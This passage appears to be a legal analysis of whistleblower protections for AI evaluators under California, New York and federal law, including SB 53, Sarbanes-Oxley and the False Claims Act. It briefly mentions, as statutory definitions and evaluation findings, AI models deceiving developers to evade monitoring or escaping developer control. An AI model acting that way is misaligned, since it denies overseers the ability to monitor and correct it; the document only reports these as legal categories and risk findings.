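The California Supreme Court dealt with the known-facts limit in a case about a bartender. She told the nightclub's owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. An appeals court relied on *Mize-Kurzman* to hold that she had disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew he had not paid her.

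In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee can "disclose" a violation the recipient already knows about. Justice Liu gave the example of home sellers, who must disclose whether the house has an oven even though buyers can see for themselves. Section 1102.5 also protects reports to someone with authority to "correct" a violation, which that person can do even if they already knew about it. A narrower reading would have discouraged a second employee from backing up the first.

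This ruling may help evaluators more than the job-duty clause does. A tester's manager commissioned the test and has read the result, and by step 2 may have told senior leadership about it. Several testers may have found the same fault. After *Garcia-Brower*, a report that the company is breaking the law does not lose protection for any of these reasons.

The court disapproved *Mize-Kurzman* only where the two decisions conflict, so the rule about merely checking whether a practice is legal may survive. A tester who asks the legal department "are we allowed to release this?" has a weaker claim to protection than one who writes that she believes the release would be illegal and explains why.

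A lawyer the court had appointed to argue the other side warned that the court's reading could turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the law has been broken, which excludes mere disagreements about policy or discretionary decisions. Section 1102.5 therefore does not protect an evaluator who argues with her manager over a severity rating, unless something unlawful follows from the rating.

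### Proving why the company dismissed her

Section 1102.6 sets the same burdens of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley. The employee must show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. California has no counterpart to the special rule that made Farrington, the federal safety inspector, prove a retaliatory motive, so an evaluator has the same burden as any other employee.

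Employers can still win these cases. Vatalaro, an analyst, had complained to Sacramento County that her work was below her job grade, according to SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial*. The court ruled for the county without a trial because strong evidence showed that she had been insubordinate, disrespectful and dishonest, according to LCW's *County Defeats Whistleblower Claim That Employee Was Working Below Her Classification*. In July 2025 another California appeals court held that an employer who proves this defence can also avoid paying the employee's legal fees, as Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* reports.

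Micheli (2023) describes SB 497, a bill passed later that year, under which the law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected act. If a tester reports a breach of the law on 1 March and the company dismisses her on 20 May, 80 days later, the company has to rebut that presumption. If it dismisses her on 10 June, after the 90 days have passed, she needs other evidence of retaliation.

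A finding starts the 90-day period only if it is a protected report, and most findings don't qualify because they disclose no breach of any law. Even an evaluator who files findings every week may therefore fall outside the presumption, which makes it less favorable to evaluators, and less of a concern for their employers, than it first appears.

### SB 53 makes some safety promises binding

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies don't always publish how much computing they use, so an employee may not be able to tell from public information whether her company qualifies. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI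 and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the list is probably longer now.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds it uses, and to comply with it. This changes the position of a tester whose model fails its developer's published threshold, because elsewhere that threshold is only company policy. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Each violation of these rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

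Suppose the company states in its framework that it will not release a model above the threshold without certain safeguards. If it is about to release such a model without those safeguards, the tester can report a breach of California law. If the company announces that the model passed, she can report that too, and her earlier report will make it harder for the company to claim good faith. Any employee, including a software engineer or a lawyer, can make such a report under section 1102.5, and the job-duty clause applies.

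A framework that promises only to "consider" further safeguards is hard to violate. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer could raise a threshold that its model has just failed. The tester could then report only a failure to publish or justify the change, or a misleading statement about it.

### Covered employees and catastrophic risk

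SB 53's second form of protection covers reports that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has not broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) had urged California to protect warnings about public safety even when a company had broken none of its own policies, and this provision partly does that.

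Only a "covered employee" can use this ground, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
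- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

SB 53 reverses the manager rule. McKenzie, the personnel director, lost because warning the company was her job. Under SB 53, an evaluator qualifies for protection because her job is to assess danger, while a marketing manager who comes across the same test result does not qualify.

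SB 53 also reverses the developer's best argument. Under the manager rule, the developer would argue that the report was part of the employee's job, but under SB 53 it would argue that safety was someone else's job. It might well argue this against a red teamer who was assigned to test for offensive jokes and happened to find instructions for a nerve agent. The Supreme Court warned in *Garcetti* against overly broad job descriptions, but SB 53 gives companies a reason to write narrow ones.

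The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading could include anyone in information security, because stolen weights are on the list, while a narrow reading might include only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. The notice of rights that a developer must give its covered employees will be useful evidence. The developer must either display the notice at work or send it every year and have each covered employee acknowledge it. A company that sent the annual notice to a tester will have difficulty denying later that she was covered.

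SB 53 has no job-duty clause like the one in section 1102.5, but a developer would have only a weak argument that the legislature therefore meant to exclude job-duty reports. This part of the law protects, by definition, people whose job is to deal with the risk, and it expressly protects what they tell their superiors. Excluding their routine reports would leave very little protected. The Act also instructs courts to construe it liberally.

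"Catastrophic risk" is a much more serious obstacle. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
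- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently not bad enough to report. The law's casualty threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined in a single incident, so 45 deaths and six serious injuries would qualify, but ten separate poisonings that each harm 20 people would not. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out doesn't qualify either, even if it harms thousands. The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, an exclusion developers can cite in response to many findings about dangerous instructions.

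A damage threshold works poorly for warnings about harm that hasn't happened. The statute requires a "material" risk but does not specify how probable the harm must be. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths may well qualify, even though a near-certainty of 40 deaths does not. The tester needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough, but she should record how she reached her estimate, including how many people one attack could reach. Few evaluations produce such a figure, because they usually measure whether a model can do something rather than how many people would be hurt if it did.

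### Where covered employees can report, and what they can win

A covered employee can take either kind of report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. The law does not list the press or California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' own incident reports, but any employee can report a breach of the law to that office under section 1102.5.

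Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company has to update the reporter every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses. This could help a tester whose manager has buried a finding, though she may be easy to identify if only about three people ran the test. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter. It also points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for her belief to have a retaliation claim.

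If the company retaliates, the burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.6. A court that is shown reasonable cause can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could help someone who wants to keep her job more than damages would. Killgore lost his job in June 2017 and was still waiting for a trial more than five years later.

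SB 53 mentions injunctions and legal fees but not damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that this omission will lead to litigation over what employees can recover, and criticises the lack of a proper time limit for suing. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that whistleblowers can recover damages and is more worried about the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A tester who can show a breach of the law would be wise to sue under section 1102.5 as well, because the California Supreme Court has confirmed that employees can claim damages under it.

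She would probably get the 90-day presumption too. It applies to conduct that Chapter 5 of this part of the Labor Code protects, and section 1102.5 is in Chapter 5. The legislature put SB 53's protections in a new Chapter 5.1, so a covered employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger may not get the presumption.

According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of the law covered contractors, but the final version dropped them, along with third-party audits, and cut the largest fines from $10 million to $1 million. To be protected, individual contractors, who do much of the industry's red teaming, must now persuade a court that they are employees.

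### New York covers more dangers and more people

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who discloses a practice of her employer that she reasonably believes is unlawful or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The protection applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, 2022). Until 26 January 2022, the date on the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, the section required both a breach of the law and a danger to the public, except in cases of health care fraud.

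This is the most useful wording for an evaluator in either state's law. The same provision contains the job-duty clause and the protection for reporting a danger, and it sets no minimum number of victims. The Institute for Law & AI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. That reading may be too broad when only one identifiable person is at risk, because the danger must be to "public" health or safety, but a model that could help poison 30 strangers should qualify. The law also sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it applies to small developers.

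Section 740 treats individual independent contractors as employees if their work furthers the company's business and they have no employees of their own. A freelance red teamer on a six-week contract with a New York developer is therefore covered, but one who pays an assistant may not be. The law also protects former employees, for instance if a company threatens to damage their prospects in their next job.

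Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. An evaluator may have done much of this by filing her report as part of her job. A report that gives only a score may not be enough, because she has to draw attention to the company's practice, such as its plan to release the model. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. "Public body" includes members of Congress and state legislators as well as agencies, but not newspapers.

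An employer's defence is easier to prove in New York than in California. Under section 740, the employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the protected report, and it does not need clear and convincing evidence of this. In a close case, where the report played some part in the employer's decision but the tester had also missed deadlines, she would probably do better in California. If she wins in New York, she can recover lost pay and get her job back, and the court can award punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. She has two years to sue. If her claim had no basis in law or fact, the court can make her pay the employer's legal fees.

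New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section like SB 53's. Its main benefit to workers is that, once it takes effect, employees and individual contractors can report violations of it under section 740.

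### The same finding under each law

Suppose the tester works for a large frontier developer and assesses chemical weapons risk. She finds that a model due for release gives expert-level help in making a toxic gas. She reasonably estimates that a single attack could kill or seriously injure 30 people in one version of the example, and 300 in the other, where the gas is easier to spread. Property damage is well below $1 billion in both. The table shows whether her report to her manager would be protected if she works in California (first two columns) or New York (third column).

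| What she reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to 30 people, no law broken | No | No | Yes |
| Danger to 300 people, no law broken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Either danger, and the developer falsely says the model met its framework's threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the 30-person case, the California tester has no protection at step 1 or step 2. The job-duty clause keeps her claim from failing because reporting was part of her job, but section 1102.5 still requires a breach of the law. Her colleague in New York is protected when she tells her manager or senior leadership. At step 3 she can also go to a public authority, because the company has had its chance to respond.

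In the 300-person case, SB 53 protects the California tester from step 1, as long as her report explains the danger rather than only recording a score. She doesn't have to wait for the release, because the law also counts risks from developing, storing or using a model. She can go straight to the Attorney General at step 3, whereas New York would normally require her to tell someone at the company first.

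None of the three laws expressly protects her if she publishes the finding at step 4. Protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on her report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous model breaks no law.

### Federal preemption and official reports

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and some members of Congress have proposed a federal statute to override such laws. SB 53 is an obvious target, while sections 1102.5 and 740 are less exposed because they are general employment laws that don't mention AI. But if a court struck down SB 53's duties on developers, a California employee could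 no longer report a breach of them, and a missed threshold would again be a matter of company policy.

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will be the first official information on how people use the law at step 3, but it will not include findings that evaluators report only to their managers.

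## Contractors and employees of outside testing organisations

SB 53 protects only a developer's employees, while New York's section 740 also protects individual contractors who have no employees of their own. An evaluator who works for an outside testing organisation is neither of these to the developer whose model she tests. Three federal laws cover some outside testers, but they mostly let a tester sue her own employer, which may not be the company that wanted her punished.

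### Pressure without a dismissal

Retaliation laws mainly forbid employers from punishing their own employees, for example by dismissing or demoting them. A developer can't dismiss or demote another organisation's staff, but it can end the organisation's access to its models, decline to renew the agreement, or complain about a particular tester to her employer. If it ends access, the organisation bears the loss, and the tester may have no claim because she still has her job. If it complains and her employer dismisses her, the employer may itself have had no objection to her report.

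Outside testers can see misconduct that a developer would like to hide. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a developer reporting test results selectively, structuring a test to understate what the model can do, or misrepresenting results to a regulator. They add that these testers often work under a partnership rather than a paid contract, and that the federal bill would protect only a developer's own employees and individual contractors.

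A developer can also influence an outside organisation without threatening anyone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledged in the report that its work relies on strong relationships with these companies. Partly for that reason, it let each company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its private information, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but METR made these decisions knowing that it would need the companies' cooperation again. An evaluator who thought METR had been too gentle would have had a dispute with METR, and the developer would not have needed to do anything.

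### Sarbanes-Oxley after Lawson v. FMR

When Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, it had seen clients put this kind of pressure on outside firms. *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (Ginsburg, 2014) describes several examples from the Enron scandal. Merrill Lynch, which wanted more of Enron's business, replaced an analyst whose rating of Enron's shares had angered Enron's executives. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took a partner off its Enron team after Enron objected to the partner's questions. Within hours of a complaint from Enron, UBS PaineWebber fired a broker who had advised Enron employees to sell their shares.

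In *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection extends to employees of a public company's private contractors and subcontractors, according to SCOTUSblog. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. Sarbanes-Oxley covered the funds, which had no employees of their own. Lawson said her employer forced her out after she warned that the managers were overstating the funds' costs. Zang said his employer fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft SEC filing. The companies had argued that the law protected only employees of public companies.

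Suppose a publicly traded developer pays a firm to test its model. One of the firm's employees finds that the developer is lying to investors about the results and tells her manager. The firm fires her to keep the client. After *Lawson*, she can sue the firm, though reporting only that the model was dangerous would not be enough.

A tester employed by an outside firm would find it harder to sue the developer than her own employer. Justice Ginsburg concluded that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections "run between contractors and their own employees", partly because only an employer can give someone her job back. A Labor Department regulation helps the tester by defining "employee" to include a person whose employment a covered company could affect, but judges no longer have to defer to it. The testing firm has no claim of its own because it is not an employee. If the developer hires a different firm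 instead, nobody has a remedy under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Gitau and colleagues call the problem in *Lawson* directly analogous to the one outside evaluators face. The comparison works when a testing organisation punishes one of its own testers, but it is weaker when a developer cuts off the whole organisation, because the Fidelity funds had not retaliated against anyone.

The tester's protection also depends on whom she tells. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a federal agency, to Congress, to a supervisor, or to someone who works for "the employer" and has authority to deal with misconduct. She would naturally take a finding to the developer's safety team. But if "the employer" means her testing firm, a report that goes only to the developer may not be protected, so she should send it to her own manager as well.

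Some evaluators may not be contractors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment lasting more than eleven weeks in 2026, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The plaintiffs in *Lawson* suggested that a contractor is someone who performs a contract over a significant period, which would exclude a shop that sells a company a box of rubber bands. The Court did not decide where the limit lies. An evaluator that spends eleven weeks at a developer under a written agreement could meet the plaintiffs' test, even without pay. But the Court was thinking of firms that perform work for the public company, and a developer could argue that an unpaid evaluator that publishes its own conclusions works for the public rather than for the developer.

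This conflicts with the need for evaluators to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for its evaluators, which includes not holding equity in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for an evaluator's staff to claim the protection that a paid contractor's staff would have. The airline safety law on which Congress modelled this part of Sarbanes-Oxley defines a contractor as a company that "performs safety-sensitive functions by contract" for an airline. That definition is based on what the contractor does, and would suit AI evaluators better.

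The developer must be a covered company too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic filed a registration statement with the SEC in October 2026. Sarbanes-Oxley applies only once a company has registered its securities or has to file regular reports, so filing the statement is not enough. Once the company is covered, an evaluator who found that it was misdescribing its safety tests to investors would be in much the same position as Zang.

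### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is the most useful of these laws for an individual contractor if the developer is defrauding the government. In 2009 Congress extended the Act's retaliation section from employees to any "employee, contractor, or agent", and deleted the words requiring the retaliation to come from the person's own employer. If a freelance red teamer objects that a developer is about to lie to a federal agency about her results, and the developer ends her contract for objecting, she can sue the developer. The section still refers to the "terms and conditions of employment", which the developer might argue excludes people without an employment contract, but on that reading adding contractors would have had very little effect.

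An employee of a testing organisation can sue the organisation if it dismisses her for trying to stop the developer's fraud, because the section does not require the fraud to be her employer's. Her claim against the developer is weaker. She is not the developer's contractor, since its contract is with her organisation, and an independent evaluator would struggle to describe herself as the developer's agent. Her best argument is that the 2009 change protects any employee whose job the developer harms, for example by demanding that her organisation remove her.

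The organisation could argue that it is itself a "contractor" and that the developer retaliated by ending its work. The Act's reference to employment is a bigger obstacle here, because an organisation has no job to lose. The organisation could also bring the underlying fraud suit itself, which the Act allows, and keep a share of the money. That could compensate it for losing a client but would not restore its access to the models.

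Outside testers may also face the notice requirement that defeated Reed, the background-check analyst. A developer that asks an organisation to look for problems could say that it mistook a report of fraud for an ordinary test result.

### Section 4712 and the contractors bill

Section 4712 of Title 41 covers employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees, and it protects warnings of danger even when no one has committed fraud. Since 2016 it has also covered people an agency hires under a personal services contract. An evaluator who suffers a reprisal complains first to the agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief, or does not decide within 210 days, she can sue her employer in federal court.

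Section 4712 can protect an outside evaluator if a developer hires her organisation to test a model it is supplying under a federal contract, which makes the organisation a subcontractor, or if her organisation has federal money of its own. Suppose a non-profit has a federal grant to study biological weapons and separately tests a private developer's model. One of its evaluators finds that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, and reports this to a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. If the non-profit dismisses her to placate the developer, she can argue that the section protects her, because its wording does not require the danger to public health to be connected to the grant. A court might still require some connection. An evaluator who made the same finding at an organisation without federal money would have no such argument.

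Section 4712 does not specify who must carry out the reprisal, so an evaluator whose organisation is a subcontractor might also try to hold the developer responsible for demanding her dismissal. But the developer cannot reinstate her in a job at another organisation. The testing organisation has no claim, because the section protects only individuals.

The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), a bill before Congress introduced by Senators Peters and Grassley, would change that by replacing "employee" with "protected individual" and defining the new term to include contractors, subcontractors and grantees themselves. It would make the same change to the parallel law for the Department of Defense and NASA. Under the bill, if a developer hired a testing organisation as a subcontractor on federal work and then dropped it for reporting a danger,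 the organisation could argue that this was an unlawful reprisal.

The bill would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to the contract, and it would stop employers from using arbitration agreements to keep these claims out of court. If a federal official asked a contractor to retaliate, the agency would have to consider disciplining that official. But the bill would not add an ordinary-course clause, which section 4712 lacks, and it would not protect unpaid evaluators who have no federal contract, subcontract or grant.

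The Senate passed the bill at the end of April 2026. It will lapse unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The table shows who could sue whom if an organisation's employee makes a report on a subject that the law covers.

| Law | Tester against her organisation | Tester against the developer | Organisation against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, if the organisation is a contractor of a covered developer | Doubtful | No |
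| False Claims Act | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Section 4712 | Yes, if the organisation is a federal contractor, subcontractor or grantee | Doubtful | No |
| Section 4712 as the bill would amend it | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful | Perhaps, if it is the developer's subcontractor on federal work |

### What access agreements let testers publish

These laws give an organisation little protection, so its agreement with the developer largely determines whether the public will hear about a finding. METR has reported that some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval. In the pilot of early 2026, METR did not need the four companies' approval for its final public report, and sent them a draft a week in advance only as a courtesy. The companies could still redact or anonymise their private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it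 judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026 under stricter terms. The review assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it altogether, but did neither. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

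Anthropic had left some evidence out of the public version of its report, but METR had seen it. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, some of the withheld examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could learn this but could not examine the withheld evidence themselves.

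Suppose an evaluator on a team like this thinks the public needs to see the withheld examples. If she publishes them at step 4, her organisation can dismiss her for breaking its confidentiality rules, and the developer can end the organisation's access. None of the three federal laws expressly protects her for going public. She would do better to take the examples to a federal agency or a member of Congress at step 3, but to be protected she would still need evidence of fraud or an employer that receives federal money.

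Testing organisations have good reasons to keep strict confidentiality, since developers would otherwise share much less with them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of sensitivity and refers to unreleased models by codenames. It tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on private information. They may discuss specific points that are already public, but unless they are speaking officially, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as claiming that no company is close to a certain capability. An evaluator who breaks such a rule gives her employer a reason to discipline her that may be unrelated to retaliation.

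METR has since obtained better terms from Anthropic. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

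METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026 under redaction rules of this kind. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR agreed that the risk from the models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said in a companion report the same day that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

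The right to say that evidence is missing gives a developer some reason not to redact too much, but it is a poor substitute for the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. But when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the quality of their work, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Publication would also help with retaliation that no statute covers. If outsiders can compare evaluators' work, they are more likely to notice when a developer replaces a critical evaluator with a lenient one.

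Employee-like access does not make METR's staff Anthropic's employees. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and courts consider both facts when deciding who employs someone. But courts mainly ask who controls how the person works, and an independent evaluator has to keep that control for itself. SB 53 would probably not protect a METR evaluator from retaliation by Anthropic, even if it protected an Anthropic employee who had found the same danger.

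Researchers who test a model without an invitation need different protection, because they have no job or agreement for the developer to end. The developer could accuse them of hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or sue them for breaking its terms of service. Whistleblower laws are not a defence to either claim. A safe harbour, meaning a promise or a law that shields good-faith research from such claims, would help them more.

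## How employers defend a dismissal: performance, conduct and confidentiality

An evaluator can lose her case even when a statute covers her, her employer and her report. The employer can say it dismissed her because her work was poor, she behaved badly, or she mishandled confidential information. Any of these may be true, so the court has to decide whether the employer would have dismissed her for that reason if she had reported nothing. This is hard to decide when the report is the work the employer says was poor.

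### When criticism of a finding looks like supervision

Suppose a tester reports that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and rates the finding critical. Over the next month her manager sends her three notes, first complaining that she ran the test only 20 times, then calling her summary alarmist, and finally asking why she filed it two days before the launch. The company then dismisses her for poor performance and cites the notes.

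All three notes could be fair. Twenty runs may be too few to support a critical rating, an overwrought summary may lead colleagues to ignore the next one, and a late finding can be expensive. But a manager who wanted to punish her for the finding could have written the same notes.

A court would therefore have to look at what else the company did. If other testers passed models based on 20 runs and nobody objected, the first complaint looks like an excuse. It also matters whether anyone repeated the test, since a company that really doubted the result would probably want to check it before launching the model. As for the timing, she may have received the final version of the model only three days before the launch.

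Tone is harder to judge because a person warning about a pathogen may reasonably sound alarmed. In Mackowiak's case, the nuclear inspector with a "bad attitude", the employer bore the risk that the court could not separate his protected conduct from the rest. A developer has a stronger defence if the tester insulted a colleague in a meeting unrelated to the warning.

A report can also lead the company to discover real misconduct. Michael Koziara, a railway foreman, reported an injury at work. While investigating it, his employer, BNSF, learned that he had taken used railway ties home, and dismissed him for theft. A jury found for him under a contributing-factor statute, but in 2016 the Seventh Circuit reversed the verdict because the injury report had merely led BNSF to discover that he had taken the ties. On that reasoning, if a developer checked a tester's files after she made an alarming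 report and found model weights on her personal laptop, it could dismiss her for having them there. She would have a better case if the breach was trivial and the company had never checked anyone else's laptop.

### Murray v. UBS after the Supreme Court

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for Trevor Murray, the securities strategist, holding that he did not have to prove that UBS bore him ill will. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* explains that a kind motive would not have helped the bank. If UBS had removed Murray because it thought he would be happier in a job that did not require him to certify his independence, his complaint would still have contributed to his dismissal. A developer could have the same problem if a tester is upset because her manager keeps overruling her, and it moves her to a product team because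 safety work seems to upset her.

UBS said instead that Murray lost his job in a wider staff reduction after a rogue trader in London had cost the bank $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Fired UBS Strategist Rejected by Supreme Court on Whistleblowing* (2025). The jury did not accept that this was enough to excuse the bank, but the Supreme Court left another of UBS's objections to the verdict for the appeals court to decide.

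The objection was to the trial judge's definition of a contributing factor. She had told the jurors that Murray's complaint counted as one if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held two to one that this definition was too broad.

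The majority thought that "tended to" might lead jurors to ask whether whistleblowing usually gets people dismissed, instead of whether it got Murray dismissed. "In any way" might lead them to count effects on how UBS dismissed him. For example, a complaint might prompt a company to consult its lawyers before dismissing someone, without making the dismissal any more likely. The court threw out the $903,300 verdict and ordered a new trial.

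Judge Pérez dissented, doubting that any reasonable juror would think UBS was liable because it had dismissed Murray on a Monday rather than a Friday. Neither side had argued at trial that whistleblowers in general tend to lose their jobs. The jurors had also asked the trial judge in a note whose decision counted, and whether it was enough that someone had declined to fight for Murray. They were clearly thinking about why UBS dismissed Murray in particular. Pérez's account of the jury is more convincing than the majority's. But the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so even a small error might have mattered.

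Murray also argued that the error was harmless because the jury had rejected UBS's same-action defence. The majority answered that an employer's failure to prove the defence does not prove the employee's case. Suppose the jurors thought it 60 per cent likely that Murray's complaint had played no part in his dismissal. He would have failed to prove that it contributed. UBS might have failed as well, because 60 per cent is not clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. Murray would then lose, because the employee must first prove that the complaint contributed.

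Murray went back to the Supreme Court. Miltenberg and Devine argued on his behalf, in the *Brief of Amici Curiae U.S. Senator Ron Wyden*, that five other appeals courts use the "tends to affect in any way" test and that 16 whistleblower statutes depend on the same framework. The Second Circuit had replied that none of the cases Murray cited was about how to instruct a jury. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the brief suggests, but it is still real, because the Second Circuit also doubted that the phrase correctly describes Sarbanes-Oxley in any context.

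UBS asked the U.S. Supreme Court to let the ruling stand or, if it took the case, to make retaliation harder to prove, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). The Court refused to hear the case on 24 November 2025, the same day it refused to hear the case of Farrington, the federal safety inspector. That left Murray facing a new trial almost 14 years after he lost his job.

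The difference between the two tests will be small for most evaluators. If a manager cites the finding as a reason for dismissal, the report helped cause the dismissal under both tests. The Second Circuit's test matters more in a round of job cuts. Suppose a developer in New York had already decided to close a tester's team, and her report only led its lawyers to delay the announcement by a month. The report affected the dismissal "in some way", but she would lose in the Second Circuit because it did not help cause the dismissal.

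### Proving the same-action defence

In Murray's case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the same-action defence compares the dismissed employee with an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing. The company must show that it would have dismissed that other employee too, not merely that it had good grounds to do so.

The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board set out a useful way to apply the test in *Speegle v. Stone & Webster* (2014), a nuclear case. The Board considers how strong the employer's separate reason is, what evidence there is that the employer would have acted on it, and which facts would have been different if the employee had reported nothing.

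In the pathogen example, the manager's three notes were all about the report, so the company would have no case without it. If the dismissed employee had also missed four deadlines on other projects, and the company had dismissed two colleagues for missing three, it would have a good defence.

Taken literally, this approach could protect an evaluator whose only bad work was a careless report. If she reports a danger on the basis of a badly designed test, removing the report also removes the bad design. A fairer comparison would ask what the company would have done to a tester who used the same flawed method and declared the model safe. A false pass is at least as dangerous as a false alarm, so a company that cares about accuracy should punish both. If it has only ever disciplined people for false alarms, it will struggle to show that it was concerned about the method. The Supreme Court has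 not endorsed this comparison, but it fits the idea of an otherwise identical employee.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

If a developer can show that an evaluator broke a confidentiality rule, it can defend her dismissal without arguing about the quality of her work. Her findings usually belong to the developer that pays for them, and her contract will normally forbid her to share them. The developer may also be able to sue her, which is a greater threat than dismissal alone.

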